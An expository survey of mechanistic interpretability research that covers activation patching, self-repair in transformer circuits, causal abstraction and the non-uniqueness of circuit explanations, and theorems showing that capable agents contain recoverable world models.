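Single-component scores can be badly misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one name mover had the largest PIE of all 144 heads, 2.575 logits. Its interaction with the rest of the network was −2.281, so its NIE was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. PIE can also underrate heads. Nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position have a PIE near zero, because restoring one of them doesn't help while the others are missing. All nine rank among the top 26 heads by NIE, but only one does by PIE.

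Patching a larger group of heads can have a smaller effect. Patching the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the margin when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched.

The same experiments show that not all backup heads act only as backups. Of the four that behave most like name movers, three had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they were already contributing before the name movers were patched. Patching the name movers raised another backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, and changed a different one from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

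### Scoring components in context

One remedy is to stop the rest of the network from compensating. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues borrow an idea from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle would have stayed intact without her throw, so her throw does make a difference.

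In a network, the facts to hold fixed are the activations of components downstream of M. These components, called witnesses, keep the values they had on the original prompt:

NIE with witnesses W = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

In GPT-2's circuit, the ordinary NIE is 0.74 for the group of backup heads and 0.14 for the primary name movers. With witnesses, the values are 0.60 for the backup heads and 1.16 for the primary name movers. Researchers rarely know which witnesses to choose, so the method averages over random choices. A learning procedure then searches for sets of heads with large effects, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones.

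Witnesses did not generally improve the resulting circuits. Holding all downstream heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3 1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. This is probably because many heads work through later heads. When all of those are held fixed, a head that only passes on the position of a repeated name loses most of its effect. Scoring heads in sets helped more, improving results on all three models. But with one configuration per model, the procedure in *Slaying the Hydra* did only about as well on average as patching each head separately and ranking by the signed NIE. It was much faster on Llama, taking about 15 minutes compared with 97 for separate patching on the slowest task.

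Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, exposes the compensation instead of blocking it. The researcher supplies a set S of primary components and measures the effect of ablating another component u twice, once with S working and once with S removed. If z stands for the model's logits, with subscripts for what has been ablated, the score is

score(u) = size(z_S − z_{S and u}) − size(z_none − z_u)

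where "size" gives more weight to changes that affect the output probabilities. A backup scores highly because its effect grows when S is gone. The second measurement is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network.

Given the three name movers, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular. They also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.90, so these eight heads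 were compensating for the missing name movers.

The primary components must be identified before the method can be used, and errors in identifying them would carry over. The method also gave a weaker signal in twelve other tests on four groups of heads, where its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head carried.

### Does self-repair have one cause?

Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Ablating a component can make the stream's vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. They traced another part to a few neurons that normally counteract the head's contribution and do so less once the head is ablated.

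In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that there is one explanation after all. They proposed that the components that seem to step in were already responding to the ablated component, and that the ablation only changes the signal they respond to. To test this, they varied the signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict.

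Let a(x) and a(x′) be a core neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair, m their midpoint, and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The researchers set the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The dose λ is 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint, where the neuron carries no information about which statement it is, and −1 for the activation on the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much a later neuron or similar direction r contributed to the correct verdict. To do so, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the other statement, under the same treatment of the core, and recorded how far the model's margin fell. Their equation for this contribution is

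E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The slope γ_r measures how a direction's contribution changes with the core's signal, and own_r is its contribution when the core carries no signal. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the direction opposes the correct verdict in the normal model, contributing −2, but contributes +1 at the midpoint and +4 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the normal and ablated models would think that a backup had switched on, although the slope was the same throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

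Of the 81 directions tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with R², the share of variation explained, between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The size of a slope correlated with how closely the direction's input weights matched the core's output (rank correlation 0.73). In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the equation, and all seven were counterweights.

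These results are good evidence against a switch that turns on only after damage, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because most smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. Their equation also needs separate values of own_r for true and false statements, and they claim it only for doses between −1 and 1, since the response levels off beyond a full reversal. Apart from the name circuit, they tested a single true-or-false task with a one-word answer, on directions chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsity.

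One equation can also describe several mechanisms. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split self-repair on the name task into three parts. After they ablated ten heads of GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, as one would expect of counterweights. Another 0.51 came from the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so. On the true-or-false task, by contrast, Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response. Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair has several sources therefore still holds, even if most of the components involved respond steadily to their inputs.

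The balance also changes with model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads contributing 0.5 logits from Pythia 410M, the rest of the network made up slightly more than the whole loss, whereas Pythia 12B lost 0.38 logits. Backup heads still mattered in the larger model. In a similar test, holding them at their normal outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. On this task, ablation would therefore underestimate the heads' importance less in the larger model, but this may not hold for other behaviours.

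### States the network never reaches

The dose equation shows that different ablations are different experiments. Replacing a core activation with the value v gives a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so m is 4 and Δ is −2. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −4 instead of removing the signal. That is well past the value for the opposite statement, in a range where the equation may not hold. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset gives a dose closer to zero on average, but still not zero for individual pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that such an average can also be an activation that no input produces.

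A value taken from a real prompt is natural on its own, but its combination with the other values in a patched run may not be. In the patched Colosseum run, one activation reflects the Eiffel Tower while the rest reflect the Colosseum. Pinning witnesses creates a similar mismatch, because later components behave as if the earlier ones had not changed.

Patching a single direction can even create an effect from parts that have no role in the behaviour. Suppose one activation, h₁, is 1 for Eiffel Tower prompts and 0 for Colosseum prompts, but no later component uses it. Another, h₂, would affect the answer if it changed, but is 0 on every prompt. A researcher takes the direction halfway between them and patches in its value from an Eiffel Tower run, which moves the Colosseum run from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The answer changes because h₂ is now 0.5, which it never normally is. The patch seems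 to show where the model stores the landmark, although h₁ has no effect on the answer and h₂ carries no information about the landmark. Ahmad and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether patches work through dormant pathways like this one.

Choosing very similar prompts keeps a patched network closer to its natural states, but it can also hide components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names in the prompt, the NIE and PIE nearly agreed. But the swapped prompt still contained a repeated name, so the output of heads that detect repetition changed little. All four induction heads, which help the circuit track the repeated name, dropped out of the top 26, though one of them ranked second with prompts that had no repeated name.

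## Do experiments single out one explanation of a network?

Activation patching measures how much a component matters for a behaviour. To explain the behaviour, a researcher also has to say which algorithm the network carries out and which activations hold the algorithm's variables. Experiments can rule out many such explanations, but several often still fit the results, just as all the causal graphs in a Markov equivalence class fit the same observational data.

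### Testing an algorithm against a network

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute it with two hidden neurons, where ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network answers 1 if y is above ½, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
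| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher might propose that the network computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. h₁ would then represent OR, with any positive value meaning true, and h₂ would represent AND.

An interchange intervention tests the proposal by activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces one neuron's value with the value it takes on a source input, and makes the matching swap in the algorithm. Suppose the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1) and the neuron is h₁. Then h₁ becomes 2 while h₂ stays at 0, so y is 2 and the network's answer is 1. In the algorithm, OR becomes true while AND stays false, so the answer is also 1.

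Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. There are 16 pairs of base and source for each of the two neurons, and the answers match after all 32 swaps, so the IIA is 1. If the researcher had instead assumed that h₁ holds only the first input, which the algorithm then compares with the second, the answers would have matched after only 9 of the 16 swaps of h₁.

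An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond alike to all matching interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition with two translations, τ for states and ω for interventions:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not specify which part of the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A constructive abstraction adds that information by assigning each variable its own group of neurons, as in the proposal above.

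### Counting every explanation of a small network

We can add two neurons to the network, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and set y = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ without changing its answers. If a researcher deletes h₃ and h₄, the remaining circuit still answers correctly, using OR and AND. If the researcher deletes h₁ and h₂ instead, the remaining circuit also answers correctly, but it does so by checking whether either input is 1 while the other is 0. Both circuits reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, using different algorithms.

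Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many such explanations a trained network allows. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for a computer to search thoroughly. They then followed the two strategies researchers use on larger models.

The first strategy starts with circuits. The researchers listed every subnetwork connecting the inputs to the output, ran each one alone, and found 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted each circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fitted every neuron's activations given the interpretation of the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. These counts exclude trivial variants that swap the labels 0 and 1, and interpretations in which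 several neurons together represent one variable.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. Within the depth they allowed, there are 56 ways to build exclusive-or from AND, OR and negation. They tested two of these, searching over groups of neurons and ways of reading the neurons' values. After discarding mappings that only restricted a broader one, they found 159 with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

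The researchers repeated the searches on many networks, varying the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because they had to skip circuits that kept most of the network.

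By contrast, training a network on more tasks reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the network was trained to compute more logic gates, from one up to four. Beyond four, the change was no longer statistically significant. The number probably fell because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for duplicate routes.

Some of the explanations in these counts differ only in minor ways. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so a layer that only copies the previous one adds to the total. A circuit also counts separately from a smaller perfect circuit inside it. But preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

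It is also unclear what the counts imply for language models, which are far larger than these networks and perform far more tasks. Size and number of tasks pushed the count in opposite directions, so one can't extrapolate from either trend. The architecture and data differ too. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network on more realistic data, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

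A stricter test would reject some of these explanations. Suppose we run the four-neuron network on the base input (1, 0) but replace h₁ with its value from the source input (0, 0). OR becomes false, so the first algorithm outputs 0, but h₃ is still 1 and the network outputs 1. Neither circuit fully explains the intact network, although each works alone.

IIA can also miss errors in an explanation's intermediate variables because it compares only final answers, and it does not require interventions on the neurons that the explanation leaves out. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, using explanations known to be right and others they had deliberately broken. The only measures that reliably separated the two were causal ones that also tested the omitted parts.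 The researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, does this, and its value can stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions. It can expose a wrong explanation, but it does not guarantee that only one right explanation exists.

### When the mapping can be anything

In trained networks, the variables of an algorithm rarely occupy separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these variables in any grouping of the neurons, but they could after rotating the space of activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to learn a rotation in which swapping a variable's value between inputs has the same effect in the network as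 in the algorithm.

Such a search can succeed for the wrong reason if the mapping is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, in the sense that interchange interventions test. Their theorem makes these further assumptions:

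- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The activations in every layer identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

If the activations reveal the whole input, an unrestricted mapping can compute any of the algorithm's variables from them. When a swap creates a new combination of values, the mapping can translate it into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore no evidence for one algorithm over another.

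Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a mapping can be learned from limited data, which the theorem does not show. The task was to choose between two names in a sentence, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Their mapping was an eight-layer reversible neural network. With it, IIA was nearly perfect at every stage of Pythia 410M's training, even when the model's weights were random, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. With a linear mapping, IIA followed the model's performance much more closely.

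One reply is therefore to allow only linear mappings. This assumes that networks store variables along directions, which Hewitt's steering experiments gave some reason to doubt. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They lean towards the linear result but acknowledge that they cannot formally justify this.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a mapping by what it predicts. They accept that even a contrived mapping gives control over the network in principle, and they are willing to say that the network then implements the algorithm. But they consider the mapping a poor explanation unless it carries over to new inputs. For instance, if a network has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the natural algorithm, the same algorithm should predict its answers once it learns to recognise arrows. The eight-layer mapping fails this kind of test, because its IIA was low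 on test sentences with names that had not occurred in its training data.

Linear mappings can go wrong too. Suppose a model represents a subject's gender as g, with −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the number of the coming verb as n, with negative values for "is" and positive ones for "are". Gender has no effect on the verb, so n is −1 after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Now describe the same activations by two new variables:

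u = g and v = n − g

For the man, u is −1 and v is 0. Copying u from the woman's sentence makes it +1, and translating back gives n = u + v = 1, so the model continues with "are". Only the mapping links gender to the verb, but the swap makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by gender.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a mapping of this kind in Pythia 1B, using a search only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The paper proves that an invertible linear mapping can create such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too.

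It is implausible that gender determines a verb's number, but the same mistake can support a believable explanation. An earlier benchmark suggested that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for the carried 1. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible search found two directions that seemed to hold it. Swapping the variable's value changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. However, removing both directions only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.

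Self-repair might have hidden some of the damage, so this result is not conclusive. The geometry gives further evidence, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up.

### Several explanations, or one mechanism found several times?

One response is to stop expecting a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Someone who wants to predict or steer a network could likewise accept any explanation that serves that purpose. But two explanations may predict the same results for every intervention tried so far and different results for the next one.

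In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network does have one true explanation, which is its own internal computations. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard would exclude explanations that only reproduce the outputs. It is less helpful for choosing between summaries of the computation. We know every step that the four-neuron network computes, for example, and can still summarize those steps in more than one way.

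The explanations may also differ less than they seem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, which might suggest separate mechanisms.

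However, connections found with only one group of tokens also improved performance on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups preserved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches gave different circuits even when the tokens were equally common. The search deletes connections one at a time, so when two routes are redundant, a small difference can determine which one it keeps. Some SAE features varied between runs in a similar way.

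To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. The tests detected the difference in six models where direct ablations had shown that the two rules used different components. For the copying task, their conclusion covers only connections between whole components, so a component could still use different features for common and rare tokens.

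Circuits can also overlap for reasons unrelated to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. With attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, a typical example shared 88.6 percent of its circuit with the task's. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With individual neurons as the parts, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's, but a typical example shared only 3.9 percent of its circuit with the task's.

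Those figures come from the gradient-based method EAP-IG. Li and Subramani also used a second method. For the same task, its component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 with those from EAP-IG, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Similar circuits may therefore reflect general-purpose parts of the model, or a bias of one search method.

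In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share a mechanism without first describing it. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. For each model, they make variants by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism intact. They then check whether the first model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the second model, and repeat the check with the models swapped.

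Each check should come out either way about equally often if the models share a mechanism, whereas models with different mechanisms should each consistently resemble their own variants more. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 (a consistent difference) to 1 (no consistent difference).

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers they had built to detect whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six designs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between models with the same design. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting models. On the task of choosing between two names, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier reports that these families use different circuits.

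A researcher could use this method to study a small model in place of a large one. But making the variants requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If the identified circuit is wrong or incomplete, the variants may not share the original's mechanism. Models in one family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar even without a shared mechanism.

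### Certifying agreement instead of uniqueness

For some purposes it does not matter which explanation is right, as long as all the remaining ones predict the same results. In September 2026, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* introduced a certification method, Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), that checks whether they do. ISS repeatedly runs an intervention whose result the candidate models predict differently, then discards the models that were wrong.

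ISS starts with every model that fits the passive data and the case at hand as a candidate. The user chooses which interventions to allow, assigns each a cost, and sets a maximum cost per intervention. At each step, ISS normally picks the lowest-cost intervention that separates two candidates. It issues a certificate once no allowed intervention within the limit separates any two remaining candidates. If no candidates remain, the true model was not among the initial candidates.

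If the true model is among the candidates, ISS never discards it, because it never makes a wrong prediction. When the search stops, the remaining models all make the same predictions for every intervention within the limit. Since the true model is one of them, those predictions are correct.

No method that relies only on passive data can give this guarantee. Let d(P, P′) be the share of allowed interventions on which candidates P and P′ predict different results. If both fit the data, a passive learner has no way to tell which is true. Whatever model it chooses, the distances from that model to P and to P′ add up to at least d(P, P′), so at least one of them is half of d(P, P′) or more. Therefore

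worst-case error ≥ ½ · max d(P, P′)

where the maximum is over all pairs of candidates that fit. If two of them disagree on 40 percent of interventions, a passive learner must risk being wrong on at least 20 percent. More data will not help if the combinations that would separate them never occur.

In the researchers' test with three coloured digits, the first digit selects the second if it is below 5 and the third otherwise. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the passive data, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could answer correctly using either shape or colour. This is why the classifiers had a 26 percent error rate on edited images. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the rate fell to 3 percent with enough data, because the data then included combinations of shape and colour that distinguished the two strategies.

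Each candidate for ISS was a small causal model in which the network computes a value for each digit from its size and colour, then passes on the value of the selected digit. An edit could recolour a digit, which counted as a change equal to the difference in hue on a scale from 0 to 1, or replace it with a digit of the other size, which counted as a change of 1. With a limit of 0.5, ISS needed an average of 13.6 edits per image for the 15 networks whose design matched the candidates. The total change per image averaged 4.0, compared with 33.9 for edits chosen without regard to disagreement. The true model was among the candidates for 96 percent of images, and every certificate for those images was correct to within 0.05 in the network's output probability.

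Three other networks had a hidden bypass. In every candidate, the impression of the first digit determined the choice between the other two, but these networks made that choice through a separate route. ISS still predicted the effects of image edits correctly, because the candidates could reproduce that behaviour. The certificates failed when they also covered interventions that set the impression directly. These interventions had no effect in the real networks, but the candidates all predicted the same effect, so ISS had no basis for selecting them. With a limit of 1, 97 percent of these runs ended in a void certificate, and nothing in the procedure revealed the error.

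The remedy is to test some interventions on which the candidates agree. Twenty random checks of this kind could refute 69 percent of the void certificates. If the surviving candidates are wrong about 5 percent of the allowed interventions, about 60 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake. Passing such checks makes a large error unlikely but does not prove that the true model is among the candidates.

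Each of these networks also had a single unit for its estimate of each digit, so the researchers knew where to intervene. In a language model, they would first have to learn a mapping from activations to variables. ISS looks for disagreements among candidates, so it would not detect a spurious mapping, such as the one for the carried digit, if every candidate relied on it.

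## Does a capable AI system contain a causal model that can be read out?

The last four sections used graphs to describe the parts of a network. A graph could also describe what a system has learned about the world, and an overseer could use it to see what the system expects its actions to do. Some researchers try to infer this graph from the system's choices, and have proved that the choices of a sufficiently capable system must reveal one. Others look for it inside the network by running structure learning on a language model's attention weights.

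### What an adaptable agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps deciding well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. The paper models a single decision as an influence diagram. The agent may observe some variables, then chooses an action and receives a utility that depends on the action and the state of the world. The proof assumes that the action does not change the parts of the world that affect the utility, which is reasonable for diagnosis or classification but not for steering a robot.

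The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Each change is an intervention that sets a variable to a value or transforms its value without reference to other variables. A change can also be a mixture, in which each of several interventions happens with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise in the changed environment.

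Suppose a hospital's AI system decides whether to refer patients for depression treatment without knowing anything about the individual patient. Referring is worth 3 if the patient is depressed and −1 if not, and not referring is worth 0. If a share p of patients are depressed, a referral is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average, so the system should refer when p is above ¼.

In the hospital's records, insomnia and depression tend to occur together. To find out whether the system treats insomnia as a cause of depression, we tell it that the patients come from a ward so noisy that nobody sleeps. This is the intervention do(insomnia = 1). If the system refers them, we learn only that its p for this ward is above ¼. To find the exact value, we offer a mixture. With probability q the patient comes from the noisy ward, and otherwise from a group whom doctors have cured of depression. A referral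 is then worth

q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

A system with no regret starts referring at q = 1/(4p). If it starts at q = 0.5, then p is 0.5. We repeat the test with a ward where a sleeping pill has ended all insomnia. If the system starts referring there at q = 0.83, then p is 0.3. The system therefore decides as if insomnia causes depression. If depression caused insomnia and not the reverse, changing insomnia would not affect the rate of depression, and the system would start referring at the same q in both tests.

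Regret makes our estimate of p from the switching point less precise. If the system's regret can be as high as 0.1, the estimate can fall anywhere from 0.45 to 0.56 when the true p is 0.5, and from 0.27 to 0.33 when it is 0.3. These ranges don't overlap, so we can still detect the arrow, but we might miss it if the true values were 0.50 and 0.45.

The general proof repeats this step, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and working back through their causes. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may lack weak arrows but contains no false ones. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under all these changes.

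The theorem covers all environments except a set of measure zero, and the usual defence of faithfulness makes the same kind of exception. The theorem can fail if a variable changes only the spread of another. Average utility might then stay the same, so we could learn nothing about that variable from the agent's choices.

The result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because choices made under interventions are more than passive data. It also implies that no training method can guarantee low regret in both wards from the hospital's records without further data or assumptions, because the records do not determine the arrow's direction.

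Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever both options were within its permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30 percent of the difference in value between the two options, the procedure correctly identified which variable caused the other in about 90 percent of environments, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agent was not a trained network, and real environments have many more variables.

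To use this method, an overseer would need a complete list of the relevant variables, the system's utility function, and its choice under every mixture of interventions. The overseer would also have to know that the system's regret is low in every case. Checking that could require carrying out the interventions, which would reveal the causal graph without the system's help. The theorem is therefore more useful as an argument about what adaptable systems must know than as a way to read out a particular system's causal model. It also excludes actions that change the relevant parts of the world, so we can learn little from it about what a system expects its own actions to do. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to the excluded actions.

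### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change the world. The agent must achieve many goals in one environment, rather than adapt to changed environments. The environment has a finite number of states, and action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). Every state can be reached from every other. The table of these probabilities is the world model, and it directly gives the effects of each action.

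A goal is either a sequence of conditions or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must meet each condition in a sequence immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not randomise. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

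Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 30 percent of tries, and an overseer wants to find out whether the robot's choices reflect this. The overseer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press the red button, then try the grip ten times and succeed at most k times;
- press the blue button, then try the grip ten times and succeed more than k times.

The robot cannot influence how many tries succeed, so its only choice is which button to press. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore presses blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3. It would switch between those two values only if the success rate were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so two button presses are enough to estimate the rate roughly.

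In general, the agent switches near the median number of successes. If P̂ is the resulting estimate of the probability P, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1. For the gripper with 100 tries, the error is at most 0.048 if δ is 0.1. A δ of 0.9 allows the robot to do far worse than the best possible agent, but the error is still at most 0.145. An agent with any fixed δ below 1 must have an accurate model if it pursues deep enough goals.

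The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at 100 tries and a δ of 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the probability. The agent could treat a rare disaster as impossible and still meet the theorem's assumptions.

Short-sighted agents need not have such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals for the next step, even perfect performance puts no useful bound on any transition probability. To reach a state in one step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there. The right choice between two actions is the same whether their chances of success are 90 and 80 percent or 20 and 10 percent.

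The researchers tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

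These agents planned with an explicit model, which the procedure did not see. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents built without a model acquire one. The errors are about as large as one would expect from the agents' limited experience. With 100 state-action pairs, 10,000 steps allow about 100 tries of each, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an error of about 0.03 on average. Most of the error probably came from the agents' own models, so the procedure was recovering what they had learned, including their mistakes.

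An overseer who wants to know a system's beliefs would want to see the mistaken ones too. The theorem as stated recovers the true probabilities, because it assumes that the agent performs well in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also describe a version that assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. Comparing it with the true probabilities would show where the agent misjudges its actions.

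The procedure needs no access to activations, so an outside auditor could use it on a system whose weights are private. However, it may miss knowledge that the system uses poorly when planning, which a probe might find. It also leaves some causal questions open. If insomnia and depression are both part of the state, the agent can plan with the probability of each combination without knowing which causes the other. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

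### How much do these theorems prove?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn an internal model, but they prove only that the agent's policy encodes one, and they acknowledge that the agent may not use it for planning. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. An interpretability researcher cannot learn from this result where in a network to look, or whether the network contains anything like a compact graph.

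*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise. For randomising agents, δ must be below ½, because the robot in the gripper example could meet a δ of ½ by flipping a coin to choose its button, without knowing anything about the gripper. It would succeed half the time whatever k was, which is at least half the best possible chance. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not handle goals with many alternatives, because choices between two sequences are enough to reveal the probabilities.

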